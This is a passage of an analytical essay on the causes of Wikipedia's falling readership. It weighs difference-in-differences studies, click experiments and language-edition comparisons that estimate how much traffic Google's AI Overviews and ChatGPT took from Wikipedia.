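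The explanation based on new internet users concerns views per internet user. By Henner's figures, the number of people online rose 83% between 2016 and 2025, from 3.27 billion to 6.0 billion, so yearly views per internet user halved, from 59 to about 30. This is weak evidence that readers left, because new internet users who never read Wikipedia also lower the average. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, many new users live where Wikipedia is weak or, in mainland China, blocked. Growth in the number of users also complicates per-person figures for the rest of the web. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, reports that visits to the top million websites fell 12.2% while the number of people online grew 24%, which cuts visits per person by 29%.

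Villa notes that English Wikipedia has lost the smallest share of its views, even though English speakers have taken up chatbots heavily and the best models work best in English. AI Overviews also came to English searches first. This pattern is hard to explain if AI alone caused the decline in views. English Wikipedia may have started from a stronger position, with fresher articles and readers all over the world, but Villa has not found a way to test this.

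### The Foundation's view and Henner's

The Foundation's plan calls the fall "not a temporary phenomenon, but a structural shift". It wants more people to come directly, through its apps and through links from other services. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) gives one target as keeping the drop in pageviews from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026, so the Foundation expects the fall to continue and hopes to slow it.

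Henner, who chaired the Foundation's board from 2016 to 2018, thinks AI summaries are too convenient an explanation for the fall in traffic. He writes that "AI is an accelerant, not the fire", and says the underlying cause is a change in how people, especially young people, get knowledge. He also blames Wikipedia's failure to serve readers in poorer countries. The Foundation's explanation is mostly about other companies' products, while Henner's is about choices the Foundation and the volunteers made.

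The evidence that Wikipedia's traffic began falling before ChatGPT varies by source. Similarweb and Semrush both show search visits falling before ChatGPT's release, and many of the occupation articles were also losing readers by then. Henner's yearly totals are weaker support, because human pageviews may not have fallen at all before 2025 once the 2016 figure is corrected for hidden bots. The 2025 drop came when ChatGPT and AI Overviews were both reaching far more people. A new bot filter arrived in the same months, so timing alone can't separate the three effects.

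## Estimating how many visits AI Overviews take from Wikipedia

Many publishers measure the effect of AI Overviews by comparing traffic before and after Google launched them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (July 2025) does the same, citing Similarweb's estimate that worldwide search traffic had fallen 15% in a year and attributing the drop to AI search. But this method also attributes to AI the effects of everything else that changed that year, including Google's rankings, the news and people's habits.

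Comparing Wikipedia's search traffic before and after AI Overviews launched can greatly overstate their effect. Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. Over the rest of that year, search engines sent 15.7% fewer readers a month to a set of half a million English articles than they had from December to April. The German versions of the same articles lost 10.8% of their monthly readers from search, although few of their readers could see AI Overviews yet. Both losses are probably partly seasonal, because the later months include the summer, when students look up less. Most of the English fall would apparently have happened without AI Overviews.

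### English articles and their German and French versions

The difference-in-differences method removes such shared changes. It subtracts the change in a group that an event did not affect from the change in a group that it did, over the same period. The remainder is the estimated effect.

Google turned on AI Overviews by default for Americans in May 2024 and for people in the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington, uses this gap to estimate how the feature affects visits to Wikipedia. The paper draws on Wikimedia's public clickstream files, which record how many times a month human readers reached each article from an outside search engine. The files don't include readers' countries, so the paper uses each edition's language as a proxy. Roughly 40% of English Wikipedia's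 traffic comes from the United States, while about 77% of the German edition's comes from Germany and about 77% of the French edition's from France.

The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024. Wikimedia hides any monthly count below 10, so they kept only articles with at least 10 visits from search in both languages in each of the first five months. If a count later dropped below 10, they used 10 for an English article and 0 for a German or French one, which makes the English loss look as small as possible. Other ways of filling the gaps gave nearly the same result.

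| Articles | Monthly arrivals from search per article, December–April | May–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, paired with German | 4,222.13 | 3,559.10 | −15.7% |
| German | 624.45 | 556.75 | −10.8% |
| English, paired with French | 4,305.29 | 3,624.94 | −15.8% |
| French | 577.76 | 511.09 | −11.5% |

Anyone can reproduce the main result from these averages. The German articles kept 556.75 / 624.45 = 0.8916 of their traffic. If the English articles had kept the same share, they would have averaged 4,222.13 × 0.8916 = 3,764 arrivals a month. They averaged 3,559, which is 205 (5.45%) fewer. The same steps with the French articles give a loss of 4.82%.

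Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan get these figures from a regression:

E(R) = exp(a + d + β × English × Post)

R is the number of arrivals at one language version of an article in one month. The term a is that version's usual level, and d is the effect of anything that raises or lowers traffic in every language that month. English × Post equals 1 for English articles from May 2024 onward and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change in English. With the German pairs, β is −0.0561, which is a change of e^(−0.0561) − 1 = −5.45%. The regression matches the hand calculation exactly because every article appears in every month and the "after" period starts at the same time for all of them. It also gives a measure of statistical error.

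### Why the first version reported 15%

The paper's first version estimated the loss at about 15%, a figure that is still cited. It compared daily pageviews from all sources for 52,262 popular English articles with those for the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. It measured the effect from 22 March 2024, when Google began testing AI Overviews on some American users.

The main problem was that the first version's model compared absolute numbers of views, although English articles had about ten times as many as the others, 1,458 a day against 144. If views had fallen by 10% in every language and AI Overviews had no effect, English articles would have lost 146 views a day and the others 14. The model would have attributed the difference of 132 views, or 9% of English views, to AI Overviews.

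Something like this seems to have happened. The absolute model gave a loss of 221 views a day, which is 15% of 1,458. A proportional model of the same data, in an appendix to the same version, gave a loss of 3.5%. Both results are possible if English views fell by about 16.4% and views in the other languages by about 13.4%. In that case the English articles lost 239 views a day and the others 19, a difference of 220, but the proportional loss is still only 3.5%. So the 15% estimate included almost all of the fall in English views, with little correction for the fall in other languages.

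The raw drops in views were large partly because of how the researchers chose the articles. Each had to have been among the 1,000 most-viewed pages in some language on at least one day during the earlier months. Some made the list because of a passing event, so their views were bound to drop afterwards.

The current version uses search arrivals instead of all views, about ten times as many articles, a May starting date and the proportional model. The drop in the estimate from 15% to 5% therefore reflects better measurement and is not evidence about whether AI Overviews became less important. In the first version, culture articles lost 19.6% and science and technology articles lost 7.4%, roughly the reverse of the order Villa found over a longer period. Because those percentages come from the absolute model, they give little reason to doubt Villa's order.

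### The parallel-trends assumption

The 5% estimate is right only if English and German search traffic would have changed by the same percentage without AI Overviews. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe what traffic would have been without AI Overviews. Instead, they check whether the groups moved together before the event, and the English, German and French series did so closely from December to April.

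The check covers only five months, none of them in summer. Because the data begin in December 2023, they include no earlier May-to-December period to show whether English search traffic normally falls more than German. It might, since American schools close weeks before most German and French ones. In the summer of 2024, Europeans also had more to look up than usual, because Germany hosted the European football championship and France had a snap election and the Olympics. The American presidential election in November had the opposite effect, giving Americans more to look up.

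Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a method called Honest DiD to measure how far trends could depart from parallel before their result no longer held, and the margin is small. The method takes the largest month-to-month divergence between the two languages before May and allows divergences up to some fraction of it afterwards. The German result stays clearly below zero only while that fraction is under 40%, and the French result only while it is under 35%. If English and German had diverged after May by half of that earlier maximum, the data would be compatible with no effect.

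Google brought AI Overviews to Japan in August 2024, so the comparison with Japanese uses only May to July as the "after" period. Across 315,054 pairs of articles, it gives an English loss of 16.5%, with a statistical range of roughly 15% to 18%, well above 5%. The effect on English readers doesn't depend on which foreign edition is used for comparison. The months and articles differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, so traffic in at least one of the comparison languages probably followed a different trend from English for reasons other than AI Overviews.

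The Japanese figure is more likely to be the distorted one. The Japanese school term lasts until late July, so Japanese students were in class for most of this period while many Americans were already on holiday. The comparison still passed the usual check, because the English and Japanese trends before May were statistically indistinguishable. Passing that check is therefore only weak evidence for the German and French figures too, although their closeness to each other gives them some support.

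| Comparison | What it counts | Estimated English loss |
|---|---|---|
| First version, absolute model | Daily pageviews | 15% |
| First version, proportional model | Daily pageviews | 3.5% |
| Current version, German | Monthly arrivals from search | 5.45% |
| Current version, French | Monthly arrivals from search | 4.82% |
| Current version, Japanese, to July only | Monthly arrivals from search | 16.5% |

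On 13 May 2024, two days before AI Overviews launched for all Americans, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that it also gave to people using ChatGPT for free. German and French readers got it too, so the method removes its effect as long as they responded as strongly as English readers did. If English readers moved to ChatGPT faster, some of the 5% is due to ChatGPT, and monthly data can't separate two launches two days apart. Agarwal and Sen (2026) note in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* that a design of this kind cannot fully rule out other shocks in the same period.

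### American readers and lost visits

The estimate of about 5% is an average over all readers of English Wikipedia, most of whom live outside the United States. If the whole loss fell on the 40% who are American, their arrivals from search dropped by 5.45 / 0.40 = 13.6% on the German comparison and by 12% on the French one, or around 13%. This is probably a little too high, because Google extended AI Overviews to Britain, India and several other countries in August 2024, and some of the loss in the later months must have occurred there. But Google had already shown AI Overviews to some Americans in the months that count as "before", which biases the estimate downward.

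Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also convert their percentage into visits. After May, search engines sent about 1.85 billion visits a month to the English articles in their samples. The two estimates in their model average to a loss of 5.14%, and without that loss there would have been 1.95 billion. The difference is about 100 million visits a month, or 1.2 billion a year if it lasted. These totals exclude English articles that have no match in the sample.

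They also leave out the pages that readers would have opened next. Someone who reads the article on Stromboli may go on to Etna, so losing the first pageview can mean losing the second too. Nobody knows how many onward clicks disappeared. If each lost visit would have been a single page, Wikipedia lost 1.2 billion pageviews a year. At three pages a visit, roughly the ratio of Wikimedia's pageviews to Similarweb's visits in 2022, it lost 3.6 billion. That range is 0.6% to 1.9% of the 188 billion human pageviews in 2024. The lower end seems more plausible, because people satisfied by a short summary probably wouldn't have read three articles.

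Both figures are well below the 8% fall that the Wikimedia Foundation measured for 2025. But AI Overviews were on by default only in the United States for the first three months after their launch in May 2024, and they had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025. If readers everywhere eventually made 13% fewer visits from search, as Americans may have done, Wikipedia's total visits would fall by 9% to 10%, since search brings perhaps 70% to 80% of its traffic. AI Overviews could therefore account for all of the 2025 decline, but only if the estimate for Americans is right and holds worldwide, and nobody has shown either.

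### What people do on a results page

Wikipedia's logs can't show whether someone who didn't visit had seen an AI Overview, so researchers have to observe people's searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary.

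When a results page had a summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. They closed the browser after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% without. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most cited sites and together made up 15% of the links in the summaries. Wikipedia appeared somewhat more often in the summaries than among the ordinary results, but these citations bring it few readers because people rarely click them.

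Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, so searches with and without a summary differed in other ways too. A person who asks a short factual question may be content with the results page even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a regression that accounts for the length and form of the search and each person's general tendency to click. For short searches that were not questions, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. The researchers make no causal claim, because people who type similar words can still want different things.

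Pew also had to guess which pages had contained a summary, by rerunning the March searches in April and recording what Google showed then. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* objects that Google's summaries vary from week to week and even between browsers. That is true, but sorting pages wrongly would normally make the two groups look more alike, so the real gap was probably wider. The article also quotes a former Bing employee, Duane Forrester, who calls the sample exceedingly low compared with almost 500 billion Google searches a month. But a survey's precision depends on how many people and searches it includes, and hardly at all on the size of the population. Nine hundred people is, however, too few for firm statements about separate age groups.

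### Agarwal and Sen's experiment

Agarwal and Sen avoided the problem of differing searches by randomly choosing who would see AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and their recent browsing had to include more than surveys. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. In all, 1,065 people took part, fewer than the roughly 1,500 the researchers had planned for in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

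The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of both groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, for every query. So many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treat their results as exploratory.

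Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of the searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people for whom the extension hid it. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. On searches where Google produced no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected, since the extension changed nothing there.

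Those averages come from the April 2026 draft and imply 38% fewer clicks and 33% more zero-click searches. A later abstract, Agarwal's *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), revises the effects to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 the search marketing company Ahrefs had also published a figure of 34.5%, but that was for the drop in organic clicks (clicks on unpaid results).

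Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. The first result got 0.12 clicks per search with an Overview above it, compared with 0.23 without one. This matters for Wikipedia because it often ranks near the top.

The experiment also gives a check on Pew's method. Among people who saw the normal page, searches with an Overview led to 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). This simple comparison is close to the experiment's estimate of 38%, so it seems to have been distorted very little by differences between searches that show an Overview and searches that don't. Pew found a larger difference, 47%, and much lower click rates overall. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link in the copies its researchers collected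 in April, while the extension recorded clicks directly.

### From 40% of clicks to 5% of visits

An effect of 40% can be compatible with a loss of 5% for English Wikipedia because the two percentages have different denominators. The experiment's figure covers only searches on which Google offered an Overview. Across all searches, the same participants made 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a loss of 19%. Wikipedia's figure also includes readers in countries without Overviews and readers who used other search engines.

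English Wikipedia's expected loss of traffic is roughly the 39.8% multiplied by the share of Google searches that produce an Overview, the 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic that is American, and Google's 90% share of the search market. If 42% of searches produce an Overview, as in the experiment, the expected loss is 6.0%. If 18% do, as in Pew's data, it is 2.6%. A loss of 5.14% would require Overviews on about 36% of searches.

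It is unclear how often Overviews appeared in 2024, when Google was still changing its rules for showing them. Thirty-six percent would be high for ordinary searches that year, but Wikipedia gets many of its readers from the kind of factual question that triggers an Overview most often. Counting readers in Britain and India, who got Overviews in August, would lower the required share. The experiment and the traffic data therefore agree at least in order of magnitude, which supports the 5% better than any of the parallel-trends tests do.

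The participants may not have been typical either. People who said they were comfortable with AI tools reacted almost twice as strongly as the others, and volunteers on a survey website are probably more comfortable with them than the average reader. The experiment also left out phones, which account for about three-quarters of English Wikipedia's views. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show none of a summary's sources until the user taps to see more, so the loss on phones could be larger. People in the AI Mode group who kept using it made only 0.36 clicks per search, though each "search" was a whole conversation.

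### Knowledge panels before AI Overviews

In 2012, Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and began showing panels of these facts beside its search results. Many of the panels contained text from Wikipedia.

*The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) reports an experiment much like Agarwal and Sen's. The researchers removed Wikipedia content from people's Google results without telling them and recorded what they did. Without Wikipedia's links, people clicked on Google's results significantly less often, so Google depended on Wikipedia to be useful. Wikipedia got much of its readership from Google, but the panels that displayed its text on the results page significantly reduced its traffic.

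The 5% leaves out visits that Wikipedia had already lost to panels. By 2024, a person who searched for Stromboli's height had probably been able to read it in a panel for years, and many who wanted only that number had already stopped clicking. AI Overviews took visits from people who still clicked. They can answer longer questions than a panel can, such as why the volcano erupts so regularly. A comparison that starts in December 2023 therefore understates how many visits Google's answers of all kinds have taken from Wikipedia.

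Displaying other people's content does not always reduce their readership. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review research that found that traffic to Spanish publishers fell after Google News closed in Spain. This suggests that the service, which lists headlines and links to the stories, had been adding to the publishers' traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit discussion groups got more comments and more commenters after AI Overviews appeared. AI Overviews often cite Reddit, which seldom ranked near the top of ordinary search results, so the citations gave it new exposure. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had less to gain.

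### Google's reply

Google denies that AI Overviews have caused a large loss of traffic to the web. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She says that people search more because they can ask new kinds of questions. According to 9to5Google, the company presents Overviews as the next step after features such as the Knowledge Graph. That comparison describes the technology fairly, but it is not reassuring for Wikipedia given McMahon and colleagues' results.

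The total can stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. If Overviews appeared on 18% of searches in 2025 and removed 40% of the clicks there, clicks per search fell by about 7%, and 8% more searches would have made up the difference. The experiment doesn't rule out such growth. Over two weeks, people with Overviews made about 98 searches and people without them made 93, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 searches either way. People with Overviews still clicked less in total, roughly 51 times compared with 60. By the time of the experiment, Overviews were appearing on many more searches than in 2025, so the number of searches would have had to grow much more to compensate.

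Google's statement covers all websites together and doesn't mention reference sites, so Wikipedia could have lost visits while other sites gained them, even if the total was stable.

Google also objects to counting all referrals equally. Reid argues that the quality of clicks has risen, defining a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results, Search Engine Roundtable reports. On this view, a site may lose visits from people who glance at a page for two seconds and lose nothing of value. The argument has some force for Wikipedia, where looking up one date counts as one pageview, the same as an hour spent reading an article. But Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they turned back, and found no difference between people with and without Overviews. The lost visits therefore appear to have been about as good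 as the remaining ones. In the same data, links inside the Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks.

Google said Pew's study used a flawed method and a "skewed", unrepresentative set of searches, according to Search Engine Journal. It did not offer a representative set. Google can compare click rates with and without Overviews for far more searches than any outside researcher can, and it could randomly choose which searches show them, but 9to5Google notes that Reid's post gave no specific internal figures.

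## Testing whether ChatGPT's release reduced reading of Wikipedia

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day, so researchers don't have the kind of comparison group that Google's staggered launch of AI Overviews gave them. China, Iran, Russia and a few other countries had no official access, but mainland China can't serve as a comparison because it also blocks Wikipedia.

The launch date is also a poor marker of when any effect began. ChatGPT's audience took years to build, and OpenAI has replaced the underlying models several times. A study that ends soon after November 2022 covers a period when few people used ChatGPT, while a longer one also includes the effects of Google's AI Overviews and other changes. For example, the main comparison in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ends six months after the launch, before ChatGPT was widely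 used. In the paper's later data, posts rose 24% relative to a comparison group, but Google had by then licensed Reddit's content and launched AI Overviews, so the paper does not attribute the rise to ChatGPT.

In February 2024, the Wikimedia Foundation compared monthly pageviews from 2022 and 2023 and found no major drop, according to *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions* (Bayer and Clayoquot, 2025), a research roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*. By Henner's totals, views rose by about 4%, though they might have risen more without ChatGPT.

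### Twelve language editions

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compares 12 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2021 to 1 January 2024. Six are in languages whose speakers could mostly use ChatGPT: English, Arabic, Italian, Swedish, Urdu and Swahili. The researchers, at King's College London, chose these six to vary in number of speakers, number of Wikipedia articles and amount of text in GPT-3's training data. The other six, Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese, serve as the comparison group because most native speakers of each live in a country where ChatGPT was banned or unavailable.

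For each edition they estimated an equation of this form:

asinh(y) = a + β × launch + day of the week + week of the year + c × time

Here y is the number of page views, a is the edition's usual level, "launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and c allows for a steady trend. The function asinh behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. For Arabic, β is 0.1677, so views after the launch were e^0.1677 − 1 = 18.3% higher than the rest of the equation predicts.

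| ChatGPT available | Page views after launch | ChatGPT unavailable | Page views after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +18.3% | Farsi | +30.3% |
| Italian | +14.8% | Vietnamese | +20.7% |
| Swedish | +10.2% | Uzbek | +20.0% |
| Urdu | +8.5% | Amharic | +15.4% |
| English | +7.5% | Tigrinya | +12.9% |
| Swahili | −8.5% | Russian | −5.6%, not statistically significant |

Views rose in five of the six editions in each group, so the study found no general decline. The increases tended to be larger where ChatGPT was unavailable, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth. Counts of unique devices showed a similar pattern.

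Bayer (2024), in *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth*, points out that the paper never estimates the gap between the two groups. Averaging the coefficients gives a rough estimate. The mean is 0.078 for the languages with ChatGPT and 0.140 for those without, so views with ChatGPT were about 6% lower than if they had grown like the comparison group. Because the languages are few and very different, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 17% to a gain of about 7%, which is compatible with no effect and with a large one. Leaving out Swahili shrinks the gap to 3%, while leaving out Russian widens it to 10%.

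Wikipedia readership could also have grown at different rates in the two groups of languages without ChatGPT. Tigrinya, one of the comparison languages, is spoken in Eritrea and in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which had little or no internet access during a war that ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. Internet use was still spreading quickly in some countries where the comparison languages are spoken, while nearly everyone in Sweden was already online.

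Other problems would have hidden a real effect. People in Iran or Russia could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Eritrea, Ethiopia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam gained official access in November 2023, before the data ended. Reeves and colleagues also could not account for rival chatbots. ChatGPT worked worse in languages with little training text, so Swahili speakers got a much weaker product than English speakers did. Yet Swahili was the only language in the "available" group to lose views, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused the loss.

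The same kind of comparison has detected a large effect on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reeves and colleagues cite a study that found 16% fewer questions in English after the launch and no such fall in Russian or Chinese. Wikipedia almost certainly lost a smaller share of its human pageviews to ChatGPT in 2023. If it had lost 16%, its total without ChatGPT would have been about 226 billion, well above the decade's peak of 200 billion.

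### Editing

The results for editing show no pattern. Edits rose 23.7% in Arabic and 12.9% in Tigrinya, but fell 21.8% in Urdu and 71% in Uzbek. The other eight languages had no statistically significant change. The paper gives Tigrinya the same coefficient for edits as for page views, which is probably a copying mistake.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on editing to July 2025, for English Wikipedia only. It compared edits to articles with edits to the pages where volunteers discuss articles and set policy. Just after ChatGPT's launch, edits to policy pages fell 22% and edits to their discussion pages fell 25%, both relative to article edits, but the researchers found no lasting change in the trend. Because article edits are the baseline, the study can't show whether ChatGPT affected them. *When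 the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the wider research as mixed, with effects on reading that differ by topic and muted effects on editing.

### After 2023

King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) announced that the twelve-language study had been published in the journal *Collective Intelligence*. It reports no sign of reduced usage since ChatGPT's introduction, although the study's data stop at the start of 2024. The announcement appeared in the same month that the Wikimedia Foundation reported its 8% fall. Elena Simperl, one of the researchers, was more cautious, saying "we're not out of the woods yet".

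ChatGPT was probably too small in 2023 to reduce Wikipedia's traffic by much. Its 100 million weekly users that November were about 2% of the people online. If they had read Wikipedia three times as much as the average internet user and then halved their reading, Wikipedia's total views would have fallen by roughly 3%, far less than the study's margin of error. Today's 1.2 billion weekly users are about a fifth of the people online. If they read only as much as the average internet user and then halved their reading, total views would fall by about 10%.

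A test for an immediate drop also misses a delayed one. Bayer quotes Barkeep49, the Wikipedia editor whose essay "Death of Wikipedia" prompted some of this research. In July 2023, Barkeep49 thought things might be fine for three years and then "drop off a cliff" in the fourth or fifth. Human pageviews did fall in 2025, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT. Nobody has repeated the language comparison with data from those years, and it would be harder now because ChatGPT is officially available where four of the six comparison languages are spoken.

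### Articles that ChatGPT could have written

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles within the English edition. They reasoned that ChatGPT should take more readers from an article if it can produce much the same text itself. They gave article titles to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT in 2023, and asked it to write an encyclopedia entry for each. An embedding model then turned each entry and its Wikipedia counterpart into long lists of numbers, which are alike when the texts have similar content. The similarity score for lists A and B is the cosine of the angle between them:

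similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Articles above the median score counted as "similar" and the rest as "dissimilar".

The researchers started with 20,775 articles that had ranked among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month since July 2015. They analysed the 2,206 created since January 2020, measuring their views and edits from December 2021 to November 2023. They used a difference-in-differences model to estimate how much more views and edits fell for the similar articles than for the dissimilar ones after ChatGPT's launch, allowing for article length, month of creation and a general trend.

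In the first six months of an article's life, the similar articles lost 29,013 more views a month than the dissimilar ones, with a margin of error of about 13,500. The gap was statistically significant for nearly every age limit the researchers tried, from two months to two years. The gap in edits was about seven a month and only borderline significant, and it disappeared once the researchers included articles older than ten months. They suggest that readers mostly want quick facts, which a chatbot can supply, while editors have other motives.

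After the adjustments, views of the similar articles hardly changed, and the gap came from a rise in views of the dissimilar articles. A commenter on Bayer and Clayoquot's review, who writes as Groceryheist, thinks those views were already rising before the launch. If so, the two groups were not following parallel trends, and the model may have counted an existing divergence as an effect of ChatGPT. Bayer, who wrote that part of the review, replied that the divergence should be judged against the large margins of error. He still thought the paper was perhaps the most solid of those he had reviewed.

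The way the researchers sorted the articles raises another problem. Every article in the six-month analysis dates from June 2021 or later, and GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the data did not cover most of the wars, deaths and films that people looked up in 2022 and 2023. The dissimilar group therefore probably contains many articles about recent news, and the similar group many about older subjects that gained an article late. Readership of news and of older subjects can diverge for many reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

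If similarity drives the losses, the most similar articles should lose the most. The paper only splits the sample in half, so a finer comparison would test this better. The model also assumes that the effect was the same in December 2022 as a year later, when many more people used ChatGPT. Groceryheist argues that this assumption probably makes the estimate too small.

### Hidden losses and readers who switch articles

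Wikipedia's total views can stay the same while some kinds of article lose readers. Suppose a tenth of views go to definitions and formulas that a chatbot can supply equally well. If those views fell by 30% and all others grew by 3.3%, the total would stay about the same. Reeves and colleagues looked only at totals for whole editions, so they would have missed the drop. Villa found uneven losses across subjects, which suggests that such differences are real, whatever caused them.

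Comparing articles can mislead in the opposite way, because readers may move from one group of articles to the other. In the table below, a similar article and a dissimilar article each start with 100 views.

| What readers do | Similar article | Dissimilar article | Estimated effect | True change in total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT takes readers only from the similar article | 90 | 100 | −10 | −10 |
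| Some of those readers open the dissimilar article instead | 90 | 105 | −15 | −5 |
| ChatGPT takes readers from both | 90 | 95 | −5 | −15 |

The estimate is correct only if ChatGPT did not affect views of the dissimilar articles. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method otherwise measures only the extra effect on similar articles. Views of the dissimilar articles rose, which may be because readers switched to them, but news could also have caused the rise. Even if all their estimates are correct, they can't be added up to give Wikipedia's total loss.

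Columbia Business School, where co-author Hannah Li works, suggests this happened because people rely on ChatGPT for topics it can easily summarise and keep using Wikipedia for the rest. That is plausible, but the study counted page views and did not follow individual readers.

### News, fading articles and bots

News events can distort the results of both studies. When a war begins, an article about it draws millions of readers within days, and GPT-3.5 could not have described a war that began after its training ended. The Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, near the end of Lyu and colleagues' data, and would have raised the dissimilar group's views in the last two months. The researchers capped extreme values, which reduces such spikes but does not remove them. Reeves and colleagues write that they could not account for national events in the language editions. Such events include the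 protests in Iran from September 2022, when the authorities restricted internet access. If Farsi readers came back online in 2023, part of the 30% rise is unrelated to the absence of ChatGPT.

New articles usually lose readers as the event that prompted them recedes. This decline cancels out only if similar and dissimilar articles lose readers at the same rate or keep the same mix of ages before and after the launch. The way Lyu and colleagues selected articles makes this less certain. An article from early 2022 could enter their sample through a burst of interest at any time in the next year and a half, but one from October 2023 got in only if it was popular almost at once. The newest articles therefore have high early views partly because of how they were selected. It is hard to tell whether this favours similar or dissimilar articles.

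Bots are a bigger problem for the language study. Wikimedia's pageview service includes automated traffic unless the user excludes it, and Bayer notes that the researchers don't report which setting they used. If they kept the default, crawlers collecting text for AI models may account for some of the growth. English device counts, which rely on cookies, rose 8.0%, so crawlers are less likely to account for all of it. In a small edition such as Tigrinya, a single scraper could noticeably change the total. Lyu and colleagues don't specify how they treated bots either, but the articles they studied were popular, so people probably made most of the requests.

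Wikimedia lost some pageview records from the "before" period, which could also have inflated the rises in the language study. If the loss affected all languages equally, comparing the groups would cancel out this effect.

### Bans and outages

A sudden loss of access to ChatGPT could provide a cleaner test than its launch. If ChatGPT takes readers from Wikipedia, Wikipedia's views should rise when ChatGPT becomes unavailable and fall when it returns. An unrelated news event is unlikely to start and stop on the same dates.

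Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds at the start of April 2023, and Italians regained access in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban, leaving out Good Friday. In the first two working days, less experienced Italian users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the site, but the effect then shrank.

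The researchers also found tentative evidence that Italians quickly turned to VPNs and encrypted routing, so the ban did not completely block access to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, examined whether developers had switched to rival general-purpose chatbots and concluded that any such switching did not distort its results.

No published study appears to have used the Italian ban, or any outage, to measure ChatGPT's effect on reading of Wikipedia. Reeves and colleagues count Italian as having ChatGPT throughout April 2023, despite the ban. The ban would suit such a study in that most readers of Italian Wikipedia presumably live in Italy, but the effect would have been small. If a tenth of the edition's readers had been using ChatGPT and the ban made them read 10% more, total views would have risen by 1%. Easter, which fell on 9 April that year, could easily have changed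 the total by more than that.

Outages are shorter but happen more often. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) shows how researchers might use one. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet and co-researchers used tracking data from panels in the United States and Spain to see, minute by minute, what people did instead. Other social media and messaging services gained the most time, but people spent much of the freed time off their devices. People who already used alternatives switched at rates about ten times higher than those who didn't.

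The same method could work for ChatGPT. Its website had about 7.5 million visits an hour in the year to June 2026, and Wikimedia's sites had about 20 million human pageviews an hour in 2025. If one in twenty interrupted ChatGPT visits led to one Wikipedia pageview, Wikipedia's views would rise by nearly 2% during an outage. Researchers would probably have to combine many outages to distinguish that rise from ordinary variation.

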